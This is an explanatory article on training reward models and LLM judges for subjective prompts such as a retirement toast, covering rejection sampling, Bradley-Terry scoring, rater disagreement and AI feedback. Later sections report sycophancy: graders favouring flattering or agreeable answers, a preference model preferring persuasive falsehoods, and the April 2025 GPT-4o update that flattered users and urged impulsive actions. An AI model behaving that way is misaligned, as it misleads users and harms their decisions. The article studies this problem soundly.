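# Reward Models for Subjective Prompts: Human Feedback, AI Feedback and Rejection Sampling

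## Scoring responses that have no correct answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and a response and returns one number, which is higher for a better response. Developers of large language models use reward models and similar graders in post-training, the stage that turns a model able to continue any text into an assistant that answers people. In this stage, the model writes many responses, a grader scores them, and further training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more common. The training therefore depends on the scores, and the scoring method depends on the request.

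A few lines of code can score a model's answer to "What is 17 times 24?" by comparing its final number with the correct answer, 408, and awarding a 1 or a 0. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, call such a task verifiable because it has a definitive ground truth. They call a task non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The reward must then come from a learned model of preferences, from human feedback or from a language model's annotations.

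The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) makes the same contrast with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. A reader may prefer one of them, even strongly, but there is no correct answer to check that preference against.

A subjective prompt is a request whose responses can be better or worse but can't be checked against a correct answer. Some parts may still be checkable. If someone asks for a toast of under sixty words, code can check its length but not its quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a training mixture with 5,000 writing prompts, whose responses are scored mainly by written criteria and overall impressions. Code checks are used only when a prompt contains an explicit constraint that code can verify.

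### Four toasts

Suppose a user writes: "I need a toast of under sixty words for Maria, who is retiring after 31 years in accounts. She keeps a red pencil behind her ear, and she set up the month-end routine we still use." A language model produces four candidate toasts.

- Toast A: "Maria, your warmth, wisdom and dedication have touched every one of us. You have been more than a colleague; you have been family. May your retirement bring you all the joy you have given us. Cheers!"
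- Toast B: "For thirty-one years there has been a red pencil behind Maria's ear, and for thirty-one years the rest of us have checked our sums twice. On Monday nobody will be looking. I expect we'll check them anyway."
- Toast C: "Thirty-one years, one red pencil, no missing pennies. Thank you, Maria. The bar is open."
- Toast D: "Maria joined accounts thirty-one years ago and set up the month-end routine we still use. Thank you, Maria, for all of it. We wish you a long and happy retirement. Please raise your glasses: to Maria."

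The model that wrote the toasts is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A language model's action is choosing the next piece of text. Because the model chooses each piece partly at random, four runs on the same request give four different toasts.

A grader is any learned system that scores or compares responses. A reward model is a grader that has learned from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking which one an annotator preferred, such as toast A over toast C. The annotator may be a person or an AI system, as Lambert mentions in *Lecture 2*. Training on many thousands of these pairs, using the formula in the next section, produces a function that can score a toast no annotator has seen.

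An LLM judge is a general language model that grades responses according to written instructions. The developer may ask it for a single integer from 0 to 9, as in one of the templates in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), or may show it two toasts and ask for the better one. The developer may also include a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, which the judge applies item by item. A generative reward model combines features of LLM judges and other reward models. Developers train it specifically to judge, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

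Suppose a reward model gives four toasts, A to D, the invented scores 2.0, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.7. Real scores have no natural unit either, and with the standard kind of reward model only the differences between scores are meaningful. Keeping only toast A, which scored highest, is best-of-N with N equal to four. A developer who just wants to show toast A to the user can stop there, leaving the policy unchanged.

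A developer who wants a better policy then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Here the example is Maria's request paired with toast A. Training on one toast changes the policy very little, but if the developer repeats the procedure over thousands of requests, the policy's first attempt should be about as good as its best of four used to be. Language-model developers call this loop (sample, score, keep one, fine-tune) rejection sampling. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat all used it. Lambert ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

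### Who judges, and what happens to the score

Two abbreviations are especially common in the literature. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward learned from human judgements. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, does the same with judgements made by a language model. Each name specifies both where the judgements come from and how the score is used, but these are separate choices.

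A statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers response y₁ to response y₂ given prompt x with the probability that an AI evaluator does. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Whether the AI evaluator is a good substitute is an empirical question, which much of what follows addresses.

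Reinforcement learning uses the score of every sampled response. In one common version, which Mittal and colleagues use, training compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Toast A scored 2.0 and the other three averaged 1.1, so A gets +0.9. The same subtraction gives toast B +0.1, toast C −1.5 and toast D +0.5. Training then makes A much more likely, D somewhat more likely, B very slightly more likely and C much less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

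Rejection sampling uses much less of this information. The policy learns to imitate toast A. Toast D scored only 0.3 lower but isn't used, and neither is toast C, so the policy doesn't learn that C was bad. The advantage is that the procedure is plain supervised learning on a filtered dataset, which a developer can read before training.

Human and AI feedback have each been used with both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling. OpenAI's InstructGPT used human comparisons for reinforcement learning, and Llama 2 Chat used them for rejection sampling. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which introduced the term RLAIF, used a model's judgements for reinforcement learning. *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (2025) used a model's judgements for rejection sampling in one of the conditions it compared. An LLM judge scored every candidate on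 five criteria, and the candidate with the best average went into the training set. The subject was the efficiency of light-emitting devices, which is not a matter of taste, so this example shows only that the combination can be implemented.

Some reward models learn from both human and synthetic labels. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained its story grader on both because professional annotators were expensive and few, then used the grader's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The same reward can also be used for both reinforcement learning and filtering. *GLM-5* (2026) trained a large language model to make presentation slides by reinforcement learning, then used the same reward functions to select slides for fine-tuning.

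Distinguishing the source of the labels from the training method matters most when reading comparisons. If one team trains on human labels with reinforcement learning, another trains on AI labels with rejection sampling, and the first gets the better model, the result does not show that human labels are better, because the training methods also differed.

The name "rejection sampling" can mislead because it first referred to a different method in statistics. That method produces samples from a distribution p that is hard to sample directly. It draws a candidate x from an easier distribution q and accepts it with probability p(x) / (M·q(x)), where M is a constant large enough that the fraction never exceeds one. The accepted samples follow p exactly. The language-model version also generates candidates and filters them, but it has no formula for p and doesn't accept candidates at random. It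 selects toast A because 2.0 is the highest of the four scores. The statistical method would sometimes accept toast B, and drawing more candidates would yield more samples from the same p. Under best-of-N, drawing more candidates changes the distribution of the selected toast, because the best of forty tends to score higher than the best of four.

### What "right" can mean for a toast

To check whether the reward model was right to put toast A first, researchers need a standard to compare its scores against. They usually call what a score should estimate "true quality", and in practice they measure it by careful human judgement or with a stronger reference judge. It is clear what that judgement should track when grading a sum, but for a toast there are at least four possibilities, and they can conflict.

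One way to judge the toasts is by majority preference. Among a hundred strangers, toast A might well get the most votes because it is warm, clear and easy to follow. Another is by expert judgment. A speechwriter could find A generic and pick B, which could only be about Maria. A third is by the preference of this particular user, who dreads public speaking, knows that Maria hates a fuss, and wants C. The last is by conformity to a written standard. If the company's guide to speeches asks for the length of service, one specific piece of work, a good wish and a closing invitation to raise glasses, only D meets the standard.

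Experts and lay readers can disagree about which writing is better. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, and three language models from 2024 the same instructions to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three expert judges and five lay judges then read 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one AI passage, without knowing which was which. Every judge read every pair, and the majority within each group decided. On writing quality, the experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while the lay judges chose it in 44.0%.

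The two groups also gave different reasons: lay judges praised passages that flowed well or were easier to follow, while experts wrote about the narrator's point of view and the effects of particular images. A grader trained on the lay judges' labels would learn something quite different from one trained on the experts' labels.

The gap varies with the model, though. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, both groups came to prefer the AI passages, the experts in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%. The phrase "the majority's choice" also needs care. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about writing quality ran from 0.07 to 0.22 among the lay judges and from 0.41 to 0.67 among the experts. Lay agreement was low enough that another five lay readers could easily have produced a different majority. *The Reader is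 the Metric* (2025) tabulates earlier studies in which average readers likewise favoured AI writing and literary experts favoured human writing. Those studies also differed in which humans and which models did the writing, so they are weaker evidence than one set of pairs read by both groups.

Pooling labels from individual users raises a different problem, because it can destroy the information about what each user prefers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal response to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a shared reward model scores the two responses about equally, which serves neither user. Something other than formality then decides the ranking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that in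 early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the model spurious cues such as text format.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests graders on pairs of responses that are both good by general standards, where only a particular user's criteria make one better than the other. Training a separate grader for each user could address this, but *PerSPL* (2026) points out that each grader would have to learn from the few comparisons one user supplies, whereas a shared grader can learn from everyone's.

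A judge can score toast D by checking it against a written standard, but that standard reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks whose standard annotators represent and distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority themselves, as a representative sample of the public. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", which fits the first role, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In its early work, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

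The annotators' role determines how to treat their disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer toast A to toast B. If they are standing in for the developers, the other 40 made mistakes, and the label should be "A". If they are evidence of what the public likes, the 60–40 split is the finding, and reducing it to "A" discards part of it. If they have authority as representatives, a majority vote may be fair, though Coyne thinks that needs a moral argument as well as a statistical one. Coyne also finds that published instructions to annotators seldom make their role clear, and suggests that this may partly explain why annotators agree so little.

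All of this assumes that the annotators had a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record stable preferences, some record weak ones that the question itself helped to form, and some record no preference. An annotator who has never met Maria and has no preference between toasts A and D will still click on one of them, and the resulting pair will look the same in the training set as one that records a real preference.

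## Building a grader from human judgements

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard recipe for training a reward model on human judgements. The InstructGPT models built with it are long obsolete, but the recipe is still in use.

### From prompts to a single number

The first step is to choose prompts. OpenAI took most of its prompts, up to 200 per customer, from customers trying out an earlier model, and contractors wrote the others. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so most had no answer key.

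The policy then generates several responses to each prompt, and the developer decides which ones people will compare. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept only the two best candidate reports for each query, because a model learns little from comparing a strong report with an obviously weak one. But people disagree most when comparing responses of similar quality.

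The instructions given to raters matter a good deal. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed written guidance and answered their questions in a chat room. The raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of responses could have received opposite labels at the two stages.

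More recent practice is less well documented. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media based partly on leaked documents, describes contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", but leaves the rater to decide how warm, for example, a retirement toast should be.

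InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Each response appears in K−1 of these pairs, so the pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the responses it had seen at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

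The reward model starts as a language model. The developer replaces the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the simplest version as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent prompt x and response y (4,096 numbers in a small Llama model), and η is a list of weights of the same length. Training usually adjusts η and the language model together.

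### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices and the model outputs scores, so the recipe needs a rule connecting the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two toasts have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. If toast A scores 2.0 and toast B scores 1.4, the gap of 0.6 corresponds to about 65% of raters choosing A.

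Training looks for scores that make the observed choices probable. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

and training lowers its average over all comparisons. A confident wrong prediction costs a lot, and a confident right one costs almost nothing.

Suppose 100 raters compare toasts A and B, and 60 choose A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B and P for the probability that the formula assigns to A. The average loss is −0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to d is P − 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest when P = 0.6, which requires

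d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

A larger gap would fit the majority's labels better but the minority's much worse. At d = 2 the average loss is 0.93, against 0.67 at the best gap and 0.69 if the model scores the toasts equally. Because equal scores do almost as well as the best gap, a 60/40 split provides only a weak training signal. Often only one rater sees each pair, so the model must estimate how divided people are from the labels on similar pairs.

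### One number for many people

A gap of 0.41 can arise whether all 100 raters were nearly indifferent, each choosing A six times out of ten, or 60 of them love toast A and 40 can't stand it. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same score gap in both cases, and best-of-N then picks A over B every time. This is harmless if people are indifferent, but if they are divided, 40% of them always get a toast they can't stand.

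A single score per toast also forces the toasts into one order. If one third of raters rank the toasts A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which predicts an even split on every pair when raters actually split two to one.

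*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that the standard pipeline assumes combining raters' judgements recovers the true signal when people disagree. That assumption fails when preferences are polarised or circular, even if every rater is careful and sincere.

### Scores from different prompts

Adding 5 to the score of every toast written for Maria doesn't change the gaps between those scores, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The constant can be different for each prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the comparisons equally well, whatever c(x) is.

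So if a toast scores 2.0 and a condolence letter scores 3.5, the letter isn't necessarily better of its kind, or even good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by one constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This sets a zero point but doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Because one network scores every prompt, these offsets are unlikely to be arbitrary and may carry some information, but no comparison in the training data tests them.

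Best-of-N is unaffected because it compares toasts for Maria only with each other. A developer who keeps every response scoring above 1.5, whatever the prompt, is assuming that scores are comparable across prompts, which the training doesn't ensure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) avoid the problem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by centring scores within each prompt before analysing them.

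### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the held-out group's choices 69.6%.

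The reward model thus matched a rater about as often as another rater did. A better model might exceed the 72.6% agreement rate between raters, depending on how their disagreements were spread across pairs. If every pair splits the raters in the same proportion, p to 1 − p, two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 72.6% when p is about 0.84. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would then match a random rater 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree about 72.6% of the time, but no model can do better than that. The ceiling was therefore somewhere between 73% and 84%, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where.

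Those figures cover a broad mix of requests, and agreement about creative writing can be far lower. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.070. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. After checking the quality of the annotations, the researchers concluded that the disagreement came from differences in taste rather than carelessness.

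Raters also disagree when they score stories one at a time. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 responses, and alpha, a measure of their agreement, ranged from 0.036 for originality to 0.232 for craft.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found higher agreement. It had people compare stories by a specially trained model with stories by the small model it used as a baseline, and any two raters agreed on the better story between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time. This may be because the stories differed more in quality. The seven-reader study cites similar evidence from an earlier study, which used the same rating scale and found moderate reliability when the gaps between stories were wider. That figure was for ratings averaged over several people, though, which are always steadier than individual ratings. If this explanation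 is right, low agreement depends partly on which responses the developer chose to compare, and agreement should fall as models improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart.

People don't reliably agree with themselves when judging answers to personal requests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to judge answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 judgements without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better", but 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result led the researchers to drop the slight preferences before training, leaving 291 pairs.

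### Modelling groups and individuals

If the average describes nobody, one response is to change whose judgements go into it. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean et al., 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective matters without bias. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews later work, including PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries that shows how much preferences depend on the person and the context. Other studies in the review found that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and that the demographic mix of raters and the handling of disagreement can change how the trained model behaves. A broader pool of raters gives a fairer average, but the grader still outputs one number.

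The alternative is to give the grader information about the user, u, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). Lv and colleagues mention two such systems, P-GenRM and P-Check, which produce grading criteria suited to the individual.

In the memory study, participants compared two answers to the same query, one written with access to notes about them and one without. A language model read labelled examples from the training participants and proposed criteria that might explain their choices, such as whether the notes were relevant or whether the answer made unwarranted personal assumptions. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving about a dozen criteria, and fitted a weight to each by logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with human-readable inputs. The resulting model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by participants outside the training set, compared with 59.6% for an LLM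 judge and an average of 58.8% for off-the-shelf reward models, all with access to the same notes.

That is a real improvement, but the test used only the clear preferences, and every user shares the same weights. The model has learned how people in general want an assistant to use what it knows about them, rather than individual tastes such as one user's liking for short toasts. Using personal information also doesn't guarantee a better answer. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used the notes in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%.

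### What raters over-reward

Disagreement between raters makes labels noisy, but enough data can average out the noise. A bias that raters share is a worse problem, because with more data the reward model only learns it more precisely. Raters often favor responses that are long, sound confident or agree with the user.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested such features one at a time. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness) while changing the rest as little as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of reward models and LLM judges. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5% of the time.

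People also preferred lists, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. The reward models' training data may partly explain this. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time; for list-like structure the figure was 65.5%. A reward model learns to favor a feature that annotators chose even slightly more than half the time, and jargon is much easier to detect than insight. The reward models amplified the slight preference in their data. Across the five features, the average correlation with a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

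Training the reward models on additional rewritten pairs, with the exaggerated version marked as worse, reduced their conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Not all raters prefer longer outputs. The story raters in *Rubric Curriculum RL* showed no significant preference either way. In the seven-reader study, average sentence length was the surface feature most strongly correlated with preference, and readers tended to prefer outputs with shorter sentences (correlation of −0.59).

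The evidence on confident style is less direct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a model write persuasive answers endorsing 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access compared these with answers that corrected the mistake and explained it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human labels, scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time and, on the hardest misconceptions, above an explained correction 45% of the time. The persuasive answers were both well written and agreeable, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two qualities. But a rater who can't check a claim has little to judge except how it is written, and raters usually can't check the claims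 in personal advice.

Researchers have studied agreement with the user the most, and they usually call it sycophancy when it is unwarranted. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset, by 23 features. They then estimated how much each feature affected the human choice with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

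Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM grader to record whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreeable responses was for agreement with valid claims.

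If the responses in each pair differed only in how agreeable they were, the HH-RLHF figures would give the agreeable response a Bradley-Terry advantage of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35, which is close to the effect of a 60/40 split. The Community Alignment figures would give about 0.10.

The totals combine datasets that differ widely. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, because they hold the mistaken beliefs expressed in those prompts. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this comparison is not a clean test of the conjecture.

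Shapira and colleagues also work out when a bias towards agreement in the labels produces one in the reward. For a prompt containing a false belief, they pair every agreeing response with every correcting one, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in each pair into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreeing responses receive a higher reward on average exactly when this average is positive. Because the strength of each preference matters, a few flagrant cases that raters firmly reject can outweigh many mild ones that they slightly prefer. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine pairings out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, and correcting responses receive the higher reward on average.

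On factual questions, public reward models usually scored answers that corrected the user above answers that agreed with the user, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

LLM judges also have this bias. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges also have biases of their own, such as sensitivity to the order of the responses, which the next section covers.

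### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of over-rewarded agreement happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that the company began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

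OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

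Suppose, for example, that a user announces an impulsive decision to quit a job, and the model can either applaud or raise concerns. The primary signal scores the concerned response 0.6 higher, and the thumbs signal scores the applause 1.0 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the concerned response scores 0.28 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the applause scores 0.04 higher. Changing only the weights reverses which response training favors. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published no weights.

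Thumbs ratings are also an extreme case of people labelling answers to their own prompts. Users rate an answer just after the model has agreed with them, and before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model were generally favourable, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

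The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. The failure of the A/B tests is easier to interpret because they measured what users liked, as the thumbs signal did. They therefore shared its blind spot, and their favourable results added little independent evidence.

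### Raters who use AI

Everything so far assumes that people label the data themselves. In September, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. All three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox said that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said that people had been dismissed for it. One admitted using AI and supplied what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

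A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

The article shows that the practice exists and that employers punish it, but not how common it is. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which is an impression rather than a count. The article also doesn't show how many of the affected labels were used in training, or whether the dismissed contractors were comparing responses or writing critiques.

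According to an internal document, reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A written critique can show all three signs of AI use, but for a bare choice between toast A and toast B, reviewers can check only the speed.

Deliberately reversed labels also do more damage than random ones. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer toast A to toast B, which gives a score gap of 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are random, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. If that fifth is deliberately reversed instead, A's share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.75. Toast A still scores higher in both cases.

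Labels copied from a chatbot can create a preference that the human raters never had. Suppose people are evenly divided between a flattering response and a plain one, but a fifth of the labels come from an LLM that picks the flattering one 80% of the time, in line with the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The flattering response then gets 56% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score it 0.24 higher. Checking whether raters agree may not expose this, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

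## Building a grader from AI judgements

The dismissed contractors had passed off a language model's judgements as their own. Many developers now use a language model's judgements openly, mainly because they cost less than people's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The four common designs differ in what the language model reads, what it produces and how much work it does for each response. The last column of the table shows the work needed to grade Maria's four toasts.

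| Design | What the language model reads | What comes out | Work for four toasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on AI labels | Many pairs of responses, in advance | A reward model that gives any response a number | Four short runs of the reward model, after labelling and training |
| Direct scoring | The prompt, one response and instructions | A score for that response | Four runs of the judge |
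| Generative reward model | The prompt and, usually, two responses | A written critique and a verdict | 12 critiques, for every pair in both orders |
| Rubric | The prompt, one response and a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion, and a weighted total | 24 short judgements for a six-item rubric, plus writing the rubric |

### Training a reward model on AI labels

Anthropic introduced the first design in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the model had to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt ended where the answer should begin, so the model's natural continuation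 was A or B. The researchers took the probability of each letter and rescaled the two to sum to one.

This gave them 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. They added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on both, so even the original RLAIF system used some human feedback.

Each AI label was a probability (a "soft" label) instead of a choice of one reply (a "hard" label). A single label that gives reply A a probability of 0.6 pulls the score gap towards 0.41, just as a 60/40 split among human raters does. But the 0.6 reflects the model's uncertainty, which may not match how divided people are. Bai and colleagues found the probabilities reasonably well calibrated on questions where the researchers had assigned a right answer, but that is an easier test than predicting how people split over taste. Soft labels still gave much better results than hard ones.

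The researchers also tried having the model reason step by step before answering. The model usually settled on one reply while reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 between the two replies' scores, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers used a crude but effective remedy: they forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, which kept the target gap below 0.41.

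Once the reward model is trained, scoring takes little compute because the model is small. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model can go stale. It learned from pairs of responses written by the initial policy, and as training changes the policy, new responses look less and less like those pairs. The developer can either collect new labels and retrain the reward model, which takes time, or do without a reward model.

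### Scoring each response directly

Lee and colleagues tried the second option. They asked a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 and used the rating as the reward. They didn't take the single number the model was most likely to write. They took the probability of every possible score and computed the expected score:

s(x, y) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), for i from 1 to 10

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to three of the toasts (the numbers are invented):

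| Toast | P(3) | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 5.9 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 6.8 |

For toast B, the expected score is 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.6. Ranking by the most likely score ties B and D at 7, although the judge's remaining probability is mostly above 7 for B and mostly below 7 for D. It also puts toast C first, despite the 40% chance that C deserves a 3. The expected score uses the whole distribution, so it can separate responses that would otherwise tie.

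*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares both kinds of score using four judges and two sets of response pairs with known preferences. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored one response at a time, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for graders, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

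Ties explain most of this. On a nine-point scale, the most likely score tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. On those pairs, the expected score favoured the right response about 70% of the time. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs respectively, perhaps because the judges mostly use a few common numbers.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested a cautious variant that subtracts a penalty when a score might turn out well below its average. It was slightly more accurate still, at 88.4% and 79.9%. On a subjective prompt, though, it would penalise toast C further because the judge's scores for it are split, which a developer who wants bold writing may not want.

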